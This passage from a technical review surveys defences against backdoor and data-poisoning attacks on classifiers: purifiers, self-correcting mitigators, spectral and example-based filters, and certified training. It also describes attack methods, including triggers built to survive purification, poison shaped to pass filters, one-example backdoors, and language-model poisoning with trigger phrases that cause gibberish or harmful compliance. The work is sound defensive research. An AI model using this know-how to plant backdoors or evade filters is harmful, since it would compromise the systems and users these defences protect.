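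DataElixir and SampDetox were the two slowest methods, yet both failed almost completely against Blended, an attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. They had kept the attack's success rate below 1% on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, so success on small pictures is weak evidence of success on larger ones. SemPurify took about half a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but needed 5.8 gigabytes of its memory, more than three times as much as any other method.

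A purifier can lower the attack success rate without making the classifier's answers correct. On traffic signs, DataElixir reduced average attack success to 13.6%, but the classifier labelled only 34.3% of the purified triggered signs correctly. Accuracy on clean inputs can fall too, because the owner doesn't know which queries carry a trigger and most purifiers process all of them. SampDetox lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs from 98.1% to 51.9%. SemPurify's clean accuracy averaged 90.8%, but was only 81.6% with one attack that slightly warps the picture.

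### Purification for object detection

An object detector finds several objects in one picture, draws a box around each, and labels it. A trigger can make it mislabel objects, overlook them, or report objects that do not exist. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a purifier for all three kinds of attack.

ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of a picture by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A diffusion model restores the copies, and the detector processes each restored copy. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and lie close together. If a group contains enough boxes, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. It discards isolated boxes as noise.

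This works because some kinds of image damage weaken triggers much more than others. In one test, a moderate blur cut an attack's success rate from 99.9% to 34.5%, while changing the contrast had almost no effect. Damage affected the recognition of ordinary objects more evenly, so these objects tended to reappear across the restored pictures. The restoration is essential, because without it the same attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time.

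Zeng and colleagues also tried triggers chosen to survive the process. One was a picture of a Poké Ball, which the diffusion model might restore as a real object. Another was a plain white square, which has little texture for the damage to disrupt. The table gives attack success before and after purification, in per cent, for a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes:

| Attack | Chessboard trigger | Poké Ball trigger | White square trigger |
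|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mislabelled | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.4 → 31.1 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| Objects overlooked | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| False objects reported | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 29.2 | 88.2 → 57.0 |

Missed objects were the hardest errors to correct when the trigger was a chessboard pattern, because voting cannot add a box for an object that the detector misses in nearly every version of the image. Voting can remove a false box that appears in only a few versions.

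The white square is a serious weakness because it is so easy to make. The paper's main text reports that purification reduced the white square's attack success by over 60%, but the detailed results, which cover two detectors and two datasets, show reductions of only 22% to 56%. Purification still limited the wider damage. In the mislabelling attack with the white square, it raised the detector's score for finding and labelling objects from 4.5% to 44.6%, compared with 53.4% for a clean detector.

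ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce 450 more frames in that time. Zeng and colleagues recommend the current version for offline audits, cleaning datasets and checking results in the cloud. They expect faster diffusion models to shorten the delay.

### Self-correcting programs

Purifiers give the model altered versions of the same picture, so a trigger that survives the alterations can still determine the answer. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead calculate the answer from the model's predictions on other random inputs. They do not try to detect a backdoor first, which matters because some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

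The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 58 cannot tell whether this sum is one of the bad ones. But the user can pick a random number, say 40, and have the program calculate

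27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, then 67 + 18 = 85

The random number cancels out, so the result is correct if all three steps are. Each step fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Because this is less than half, the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. The chance of a wrong final answer falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

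For a classifier, the same approach would turn one query, which the attacker may have chosen, into several random ones. An accurate model classifies most random queries correctly, even if it contains a backdoor.

### What counts as a clean answer

A defender needs a definition of success that does not require knowing every true label. Goldwasser and colleagues start from the fact that many different models can have the same low error rate. An honest training procedure produces one of these models without regard to any particular input, while an attacker chooses one that is wrong on inputs where errors benefit the attacker.

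Their definition of security therefore compares the corrected model with a canonical model, which depends only on the true data and not on the model under suspicion. It could be, for instance, what the owner would have got from honest training. Since training involves chance, the standard is in general a probability distribution over models. A correction method, or mitigator, is secure if it meets two conditions for every supplied model with an error of at most ε₀:

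- The output is distributed almost exactly like the canonical model.
- The output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The strictest version of "almost exactly" uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is negligible, the attacker's choice of model has practically no influence on the result. A weaker version, for numerical predictions, requires the answer to every query to be within δ of the canonical answer with high probability.

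The canonical model can still make mistakes, but the attacker cannot choose where it makes them. This definition also covers poisoning without a trigger, because an attacker who causes errors on a small subpopulation or a single photograph is choosing among accurate models, just as one who plants a backdoor is.

The guarantee holds only if the supplied model is accurate on average and the true labels follow a suitable pattern. The owner can check the first condition with roughly 1/ε₀² labelled examples, but in general has to assume the second.

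### Producing a whole clean model

A global mitigator produces a complete new model, while a local mitigator produces only the answer a clean model would give to one query. Each must need less data or less computation than training from scratch.

The global method of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to inputs with *n* yes-or-no features, written as +1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the features. The method assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose parity weights are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value, such as a shallow decision tree.

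The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query the suspect model and find which parities have large weights. It then discards those weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples.

The new weights come only from the clean examples, so the attacker could interfere only by changing which parities appear on the list. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the true labels are within the same mean squared error of the assumed function, each weight in the suspect model is within τ/3 of its correct value. A parity that belongs on the list therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3, and one that does not belong has a weight of at most τ/3. A cut-off between these values gives the same list for every model the attacker could supply.

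Mitigation can be much faster than learning. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of features, mitigation takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning from random examples does not. But the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. With 128 features and trees of depth seven, τ is 1/64, and a suspect model with yes-or-no outputs must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

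### Correcting one answer when the labels are linear

The local method is easiest to follow when the true labels are close to a linear function. It applies to numerical predictions, such as a risk score, and assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) inside a ball of radius 1. Let x* be the query and *f* the suspect model. The mitigator works as follows:

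1. Pick a random point *x* in the region, and draw a line from x* through *x* to the edge.
2. Pick a second point x′ on the same line.
3. Get the model's predictions for *x* and x′, and extend the straight line through them back to x*.
4. Repeat with new random points, and take the median of the results.

If *r* and r′ are the distances of *x* and x′ from the query, the extrapolated value is

g = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′)

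Suppose the correct score at x* is 0.30 and the scores rise by 0.5 per unit of distance from x* along the line. The scores at distances of 0.9 and 0.6 are then 0.75 and 0.60. With λ = 3, g = −2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.60 = 0.30. An attacker may have made the model return 0.95 at x*, but the method never uses that prediction.

The model is accurate on average over the whole region, so x′ must be evenly distributed over that region. Choosing it evenly along the line would put too many points near x*. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. The mitigator therefore draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sets r′ = t·u^(1/n), where *t* is the length of the line and *n* is the number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this gives x′ the same distribution as *x*.

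It would be simpler to imitate the addition example by picking a random *u* and adding the predictions for *u* and x* − u, but this fails because the position of x* − u depends on the attacker's query. The model may be wrong at that point, or the point may lie outside the region.

In high dimensions, both random points tend to lie near the far end of the line, close to each other and far from the query. With 100 features and a line of length 1, their typical distances from the query are 0.997 and 0.986, so λ is about 91. An error of 0.001 in each prediction can shift the result by 0.18. The mitigator drops pairs where the absolute value of λ exceeds 4n and keeps at least one pair in eight on average.

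The guarantee requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of features and δ is the error allowed in the final answer. At least two thirds of the remaining pairs are then expected to give a result within 0.9δ of the correct one, so the median will almost always be within 0.9δ too. With 100 features and an allowed error of 0.1, the model has to be accurate to within 0.1/2,000 = 0.00005 on those inputs. The true labels have to be equally close to a linear function, which ordinary measurement noise would usually prevent.

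The correction itself uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of features. For a security setting *s*, the method makes 640*s* queries for each answer and fails with a probability of at most 4e⁻ˢ. With *s* = 10, it makes 6,400 queries and fails less than 0.02% of the time. Training a new linear model would need labelled examples in proportion to the number of features, although a model with 100 features would need only a modest number of examples.

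An attacker can still influence where the answer falls within the permitted error. A second version of the method removes any systematic bias by comparing some of the model's predictions with true labels. It also reduces the growth of the error from about 20n to n^0.9 when *n* is large, but it needs labelled examples and assumes the label noise is small and symmetric.

The same approach extends to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the mitigator picks *d* + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. However, the model must be far more accurate to begin with. With degree 2, 100 features and a final error of 0.1, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that error growth of roughly this form is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

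### Why the true labels must have a pattern

The linear method can ignore the classifier's prediction at x* because the values at other points determine the correct one. If the true labels had no pattern, the labels at other points would contain no information about the label at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in this case, a mitigator that can only query the model has essentially no advantage over a learner that collects random labelled examples.

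They also rule out a method that works for every distribution of data and always uses fewer resources than training. If such a method were given a model that matched the true labels exactly, it would be learning those labels by choosing inputs and receiving the label of each. In 2009, Vitaly Feldman proved that choosing inputs saves almost nothing for an algorithm that has to work on every distribution. A learner can instead draw one large random sample, treat it as the entire population, and look up the labels that the algorithm requests. The method would therefore use no fewer resources than ordinary learning.

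This argument does not apply to methods designed for one particular distribution, such as inputs spread evenly over a ball, because a finite sample does not have that distribution. It also leaves open whether a defender who can read the weights could do better.

### Why averaging over nearby inputs fails

Randomised smoothing is a common defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. It runs the model on many copies of the query, each with random noise added, and combines the predictions, assuming that the model classifies most nearby inputs correctly.

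This assumption is reasonable unless the model has been poisoned. An attacker can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that every nearby query supports the wrong answer. Overall accuracy hardly changes because the neighbourhood can be a tiny fraction of the whole region. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the region's radius contains less than one part in 10³⁰ of its volume. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can do this by poisoning the data alone, without tampering with the training procedure. Their method avoids the problem because its points are spread over the whole region, and the attacker cannot corrupt many of them without lowering the model's average accuracy.

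Purifiers are somewhere in between. They damage the picture more than a little noise would but then restore it towards its original content, so they have no comparable guarantee.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the same problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
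2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which gives a different answer at x* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the attacker could hide the change perfectly. For example, suppose every function outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an original function with its 1 at x* and a backdoored function with its 1 at a random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would have a single 1 and would almost always output 0 for the input that came with it.

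With unlimited computation, the defender can check the suspect function's answer on one input against its answers on others. The defender draws a small random sample, labels it with the function, and uses it to predict the label of the input being checked. After repeating this with new samples, the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's answer. Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs that the attacker changed.

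The defender's best possible probability of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)), where Θ hides constant factors, ε is the fraction of answers the attacker changed, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. For linear classifiers with 100 features, the dimension is 101, so the attacker must have changed far less than 1% of the answers. For large neural networks, the dimension is typically in the millions or more.

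Limits on computation make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently, and for some classes that cannot. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than one prediction. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

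The two theories make opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls. In the game, the attacker controls the distribution and the input is chosen at random. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the input but cannot affect the true distribution, which better describes a public service where anyone can submit a query. They also allow some noise in the labels and need only the model's predictions, whereas the defender in the game can read the whole function. But the game's defender has to recognise whether the answer at x* has changed, which is more demanding than producing a canonical answer that is accurate on average.

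### The distance from images and text

Image classifiers violate nearly every assumption of the linear method. A random set of pixel values looks like static, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs provides no information about its predictions on static. The points on a straight line between two photographs are blends of both images, and their labels do not change in proportion to distance along the line. Text fits the method even less well, because sentences are made of separate words, so no continuous line connects one sentence to another.

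Tables of numerical features come closer to meeting the assumptions, particularly when the score is nearly linear in those features. Even then, real features are rarely spread evenly over a convex region, and few models are accurate to 0.00005.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-correction could lead to practical defences. To develop such defences, they propose looking for broader families of labels that occur in real data and allow the same kind of correction. They also suggest drawing on knowledge of the model's architecture or weights, which their current methods don't use.

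## Cleaning the training data and retraining

An owner who still has the training data can filter out the examples that look poisoned and train a new model on the rest. The same filter can supply the list of flagged examples that unlearning needs. Evaluating a filter requires measuring the share of the poison it catches, the share of clean data it discards, and the new model's clean accuracy and attack success rate. All four measures are needed because a filter can stop almost any attack by discarding most of the data.

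### Dropping the examples that fit worst

Early in training, a network tends to fit clean examples better than corrupted ones. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed this on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels, with systematic wrong labels, and with a backdoor planted by 250 pictures. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
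2. Calculate the model's loss on every example, and keep the fraction α with the lowest loss.
3. Train again on the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. An example dropped in one round can return in the next if the new model fits it well.

The aim is to find the weights θ and the subset *S* that together give the smallest total loss:

min over θ and S of Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over i in S, where S contains a fraction α of the data

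Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method improves *S* and θ in turn.

The owner has to set α below the true share of clean examples, which is usually unknown. If 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and α is 0.85, the filter discards 150 examples, at least 50 of them clean. It would also discard 150 if all 1,000 were clean.

Shen and Sanghavi proved a guarantee for linear regression with corrupted labels and intact inputs. If enough of the data is clean and α is low enough, each round at least halves the distance between the current weights and the true ones, apart from an error caused by ordinary noise. The theorem does not cover backdoors, which change the inputs too.

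*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that networks generally learn backdoor examples more easily than clean ones, so most of the poison ends up with a low loss. Trimming high-loss examples at that point would keep most of the poison and drop difficult clean examples. This may be compatible with Shen and Sanghavi's finding, since they looked at early training and their backdoor made up only 0.5% of the data.

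*Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes a method that repeatedly retrains a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, where the poison is more concentrated, until the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly. That model then helps to identify the poisoned examples. The owner of a deployed classifier usually has only the final weights, so a high loss may point to a wrong label, but a low loss does not rule out a trigger.

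### Finding a shared direction in the features

Spectral filtering looks for a pattern that the poisoned examples share. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network amplifies the trigger in its internal features because the trigger is such a reliable guide to the label. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the network's features R(x) for every example with that label, and calculate their average, R̄.
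3. Find the direction *v* in which the features vary most around that average.
4. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along *v*.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the owner expects, and train a new network from random weights.

The direction *v* tends to point towards the poison because a separate cluster adds variation along the line that joins it to the clean examples. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, Δ the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean examples, and σ² a limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

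‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At that distance, the poison adds 5.7σ² of variance along Δ, while ordinary variation contributes at most σ².

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small triggers, such as a single coloured pixel. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. The last column gives the share of triggered pictures that a network trained only on clean data assigned to the target class by mistake:

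| Target class | Poisoned pictures | Attack success before (%) | Poisoned pictures left | Clean accuracy after (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 92.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 92.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8 | 7 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 250 | 98.6 | 0 | 92.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

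The 8.3% in the last row is almost entirely ordinary error, since the clean network makes nearly as many of the same mistakes. The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one varied class of "pets". But it wastes clean data. If the owner expects up to 250 poisoned pictures and does not know the target class, the procedure removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. Accuracy hardly fell here, but it might fall more with a smaller dataset.

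Having to train a network before filtering is a drawback for a developer starting from nothing. The owner of a deployed, poisoned classifier already has that network, provided it was trained on the suspect data and its internal features are accessible. The network's exposure to the poison helps with filtering, because Tran and colleagues could not detect the trigger in the raw images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code, and also starts by training on the suspect data.

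### Comparing examples with verified ones

A filter can do better if it has clean examples for comparison. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the poisoned model's features and 30 clean examples per class. For each training example, its filter finds the closest weighted average of clean examples from the same class and subtracts it, leaving the part of the training example that the clean ones cannot reproduce.

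A large remainder may only mean that the example is unusual, so the filter looks for a shift that many remainders in a class share. It selects only classes where this shift is far stronger than in a typical class, then discards the examples in them that extend further along the shift than clean examples normally do. This avoids needlessly removing examples from every class, but it assumes that the attacker has a single target class. A backdoor with many targets could make strong shifts look typical.

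Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, most of which poisoned 1% or 5% of the data. On each of three image datasets, the filter caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average and discarded less than 2% of the clean examples. Retraining then brought the average attack success rate below 1%, and clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of what it would be if exactly the poisoned examples had been removed. The clean set has 30 pictures per class, which is only 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for a dataset with 200 classes.

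*SAGE* also uses a few verified poisoned examples. These show which departures from the clean examples indicate poisoning, whereas a filter with only clean examples has to treat every departure as suspicious. An owner might obtain poisoned examples from a forensic inspection or by tracing an observed error. The standard setting for CIFAR-10 needs 22 verified pictures, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones in total.

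So few examples cannot train a reliable detector, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100 instead and then leaves it unchanged. Each picture *x* in the suspect data gets the score

g(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified pictures *j*. The similarity sim(x, j) is the cosine between the two pictures' features, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest pictures dominate. The filter discards *x* if the score is 0.5 or more. For two poisoned pictures to outweigh 20 clean ones, each must count about ten times as much as a clean one. If τ is 13, *x* has to be about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned pictures than to the clean ones.

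The clean pictures have to cover the classes evenly. When the researchers drew them at random, the filter discarded at least roughly seven times as many clean training pictures. SAGE's extractor was trained on ordinary photographs, so the method may work less well on other kinds of pictures, such as medical images.

### Where the clean examples come from

Many filters and repair methods need clean examples, and an owner whose data all comes from untrusted sources has to pick them out of the poisoned dataset. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of including a few poisoned examples by mistake. One filter, which looks for unusual frequencies in pictures, caught 99.95% of the poison when given 100 clean pictures, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. The repair method I-BAU cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 13% with 1,000 clean pictures, but only to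 82% when eight of them were poisoned.

Automatic selection is not precise enough to keep poisoned examples out of the selected set. Zeng and colleagues used several outlier scores to choose the most ordinary-looking examples. Under a label-flipping attack, 82.7% of the examples chosen by the spectral score were clean, compared with 83.3% of those chosen at random. Under the Narcissus backdoor, one method based on distance from a typical example of the class chose only poisoned examples.

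People notice wrong labels much more reliably than slightly altered pictures with correct labels, though they still miss some wrong labels. *SAGE* reports that 48 professional annotators in the same study missed over 86% of the altered pictures.

Zeng and colleagues' own solution, Meta-Sift, splits the dataset in two so that a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. They reason that poisoning shifts the data, so a model trained on clean examples will do badly on corrupted ones. Trying every split is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight and gradually adjusts it. It repeats this on randomly altered copies of the data and combines the results. The sets it chose were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks.

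Another option is to verify a few dozen examples by hand, which is practical because SAGE needs so few. But SAGE was tested on the assumption that every verification was correct, so the results do not show how much one mistake would matter.

### Counting the discarded data

*SAGE* argues that researchers should always report how much data a filter discards, because the same attack success rate can hide very different losses. Its comparison on CIFAR-10 includes two other defences. Deep k-NN removes examples whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours in feature space, and EPIC drops examples with isolated gradients during training. The attack in this table used gradient matching with 500 poisoned pictures, 1% of the data, to get one chosen photograph misclassified:

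| Defence | Pictures discarded | Poisoned pictures among them | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.9 | 95 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 89.9 | 5 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 90.1 | 10 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5 | 40 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9 | 5 |

The attack success rate was the same with SAGE and EPIC, but SAGE discarded 0.8% of the clean pictures and EPIC discarded about 41%. Meta-Sift performed poorly partly because it is designed to find a small clean set, whereas the test used it to discard the 1,000 pictures it ranked lowest.

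Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the pictures, yet accuracy fell by almost five points, about as much as with SAGE. Losing so little data can hardly explain the drop. The defended training runs may have differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack. A comparison with random removal would help to test this. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 5% and 10% is a single trial.

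The results for clean-label backdoors do not show this general drop in accuracy. These attacks also poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. SPECTRE is a refined form of spectral filtering, and FLARE clusters the data by activations from all layers:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.2 / 91.2 | 92.8 / 13.1 | 90.5 / 12.4 | 53.6 / 4.5 |
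| Wicked-BadNets | 94.7 / 89.7 | 94.9 / 27.2 | 94.3 / 89.6 | 55.1 / 7.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94.7 / 93.8 | 94.7 / 46.2 | 94.3 / 56.1 | 45.9 / 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94.5 / 93.7 | 94.0 / 34.0 | 94.0 / 76.1 | 49.4 / 7.2 |

FLARE stopped the attacks best but discarded so much data that the new classifier was wrong about half the time. SAGE kept accuracy high, but three of the four backdoors still worked on more than a quarter of triggered pictures. Yang and colleagues reported much better figures, but they tested twelve other attacks, so their results may not hold for these four.

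A filter can also do harm when there is no attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures and tests it on unpoisoned collections. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single-source collections and 20% from an equal mixture of three sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and less than 6% from another. An owner who filters as a precaution could therefore lose much of one supplier's data, or most of the examples the classifier needs for a small group, without a large change in the total number of examples.

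### Poison shaped to pass the filter

Most tests of filters use attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. Two of the filters measured an example's distance from the centre of its class. The other three measured its loss, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and its distance from the main directions of variation in the data.

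In their attacks, the attacker can place many poisoned examples in almost the same spot, so that each has close neighbours and training strongly favours a model that fits them all. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can do as much damage as any larger number of distinct points. The attacker also searches for the most harmful points within the limits on distance.

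A loss filter discards the training examples with the highest loss. To get past it, an attacker can choose a set of bad weights in advance and create poison that has a low loss under those weights. If the model learns those weights, the filter will not remove the poison.

With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. In the Enron case, the attacker added about 124 emails, while the data-cleaning step discarded more than 200. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far a model adapts to individual examples, can increase the damage because the model then fits the poison less closely, and its loss on the poison no longer restrains the attack as the owner might hope.

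Filters make an attack harder and limit its damage, even when they cannot prevent it. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the owner's training procedure, which few real attackers would have. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters. They tested linear classifiers, and the damage depended heavily on the dataset. In one of their attacks, 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish but had no appreciable effect on handwritten digits.

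The filter based on directions of variation removes examples that lie far outside the main directions, while the spectral filtering of Tran and colleagues removes those that lie far along one of them. But other attacks defeat spectral filtering too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned pictures with correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned pictures and flagged 135 of the 800 pictures there. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned pictures, although a random choice of 135 would have caught about 17. The features of the poisoned and clean pictures were too similar to separate.

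SAGE depends on poisoned examples resembling one another. An attacker could make them more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack somewhat. *SAGE* leaves testing such an attack to future work.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that training language models on more clean text did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

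With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

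The finding that 250 examples can plant a backdoor may not apply to every classifier, because the study covered only a few simple behaviours in models that generate text. It did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

Tests on classifiers show no single threshold at which poisoning succeeds. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the poisoned share of an image dataset at 1% while changing the dataset's size. They found no consistent trend in success rates, which should have risen with dataset size if only the number of poisoned pictures mattered. In another test, they put 500 clean-label poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, and five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time and a sixth 26%. Tran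 and colleagues reached success rates of 74% to almost 100% on the same dataset with only 250 mislabelled pictures.

Text classifiers also vary in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), poisoning 1% to 2% of a set of film reviews made the attack succeed almost every time. On a set of hateful and ordinary messages, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned.

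At the other extreme, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the clean examples, and adds one very large example along it. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example's length must exceed roughly nτR, where *n* is the number of training examples, *R* is the length of the longest clean example, and τ is a limit on how closely any clean example aligns with the chosen direction. With *n* = 10,000 and τ = 0.15, that is 1,500 times *R*, which a simple distance filter should catch. Peinemann and colleagues found that much smaller examples worked on real datasets, but did not study whether filters would detect them.

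For classifiers too, a tiny percentage of poisoned data is no proof of safety. A fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to filter out as the dataset grows. Suppose a filter catches 99.5% of the poison and wrongly discards 2% of the clean data. With 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, it discards about 1,000 clean examples to remove 249 poisoned ones. Among 50 million, it discards about a million clean examples to remove the same number. The condition for spectral filtering also becomes stricter. With 250 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000, the clean and poisoned averages have to be about 11σ apart, but in a class of five million, they have to be about 346σ apart.

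Larger datasets may still help a defender in principle. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples for an accurate prediction, the best defence for a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to *N*/*n*. For the same task, this limit rises with dataset size, even if the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise an undefended model stays the same.

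### What retraining restores

The main advantage of retraining over post-hoc defences is that the new model starts from random weights, so the removed examples never shape its decision boundary. After spectral filtering, the retrained networks responded to the trigger almost exactly as a clean network did. Post-hoc repair starts from weights that contain the backdoor, so later training can bring it back, as happened after SAU.

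Retraining also helps against attacks without a trigger, because a model that never learned the false labels can rank the members of a damaged group correctly. Shifting all of the group's predictions by the same amount cannot correct their ranking.

Cleaning and retraining protects only against poison that the filter finds, since a new model can relearn a backdoor from the poisoned examples left behind. The owner also has to replace every part of the model that learned from the poison. If the classifier uses a feature extractor from an outside supplier, cleaning the owner's data and retraining the final layers can leave the supplier's backdoor in place, as Gu and colleagues found with a classifier for Swedish road signs.

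## Training methods that come with a proof of resistance

A filter guarantees nothing about the poisoned examples it misses, but some training methods limit the harm those examples can do, however well the attacker designed them. These methods give each prediction a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had corrupted up to a stated number of training examples.

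A certified prediction can be wrong, but it would then have been wrong without the attack too. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, argues that a certificate is still valuable for decisions such as loans or parole, where people need to know that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the data.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that a given number of corrupted training examples cannot change the prediction. This measure allows for a separate attack on each input, so accuracy under any single attack of that size is at least as high.

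### Partition ensembles

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates from a vote:

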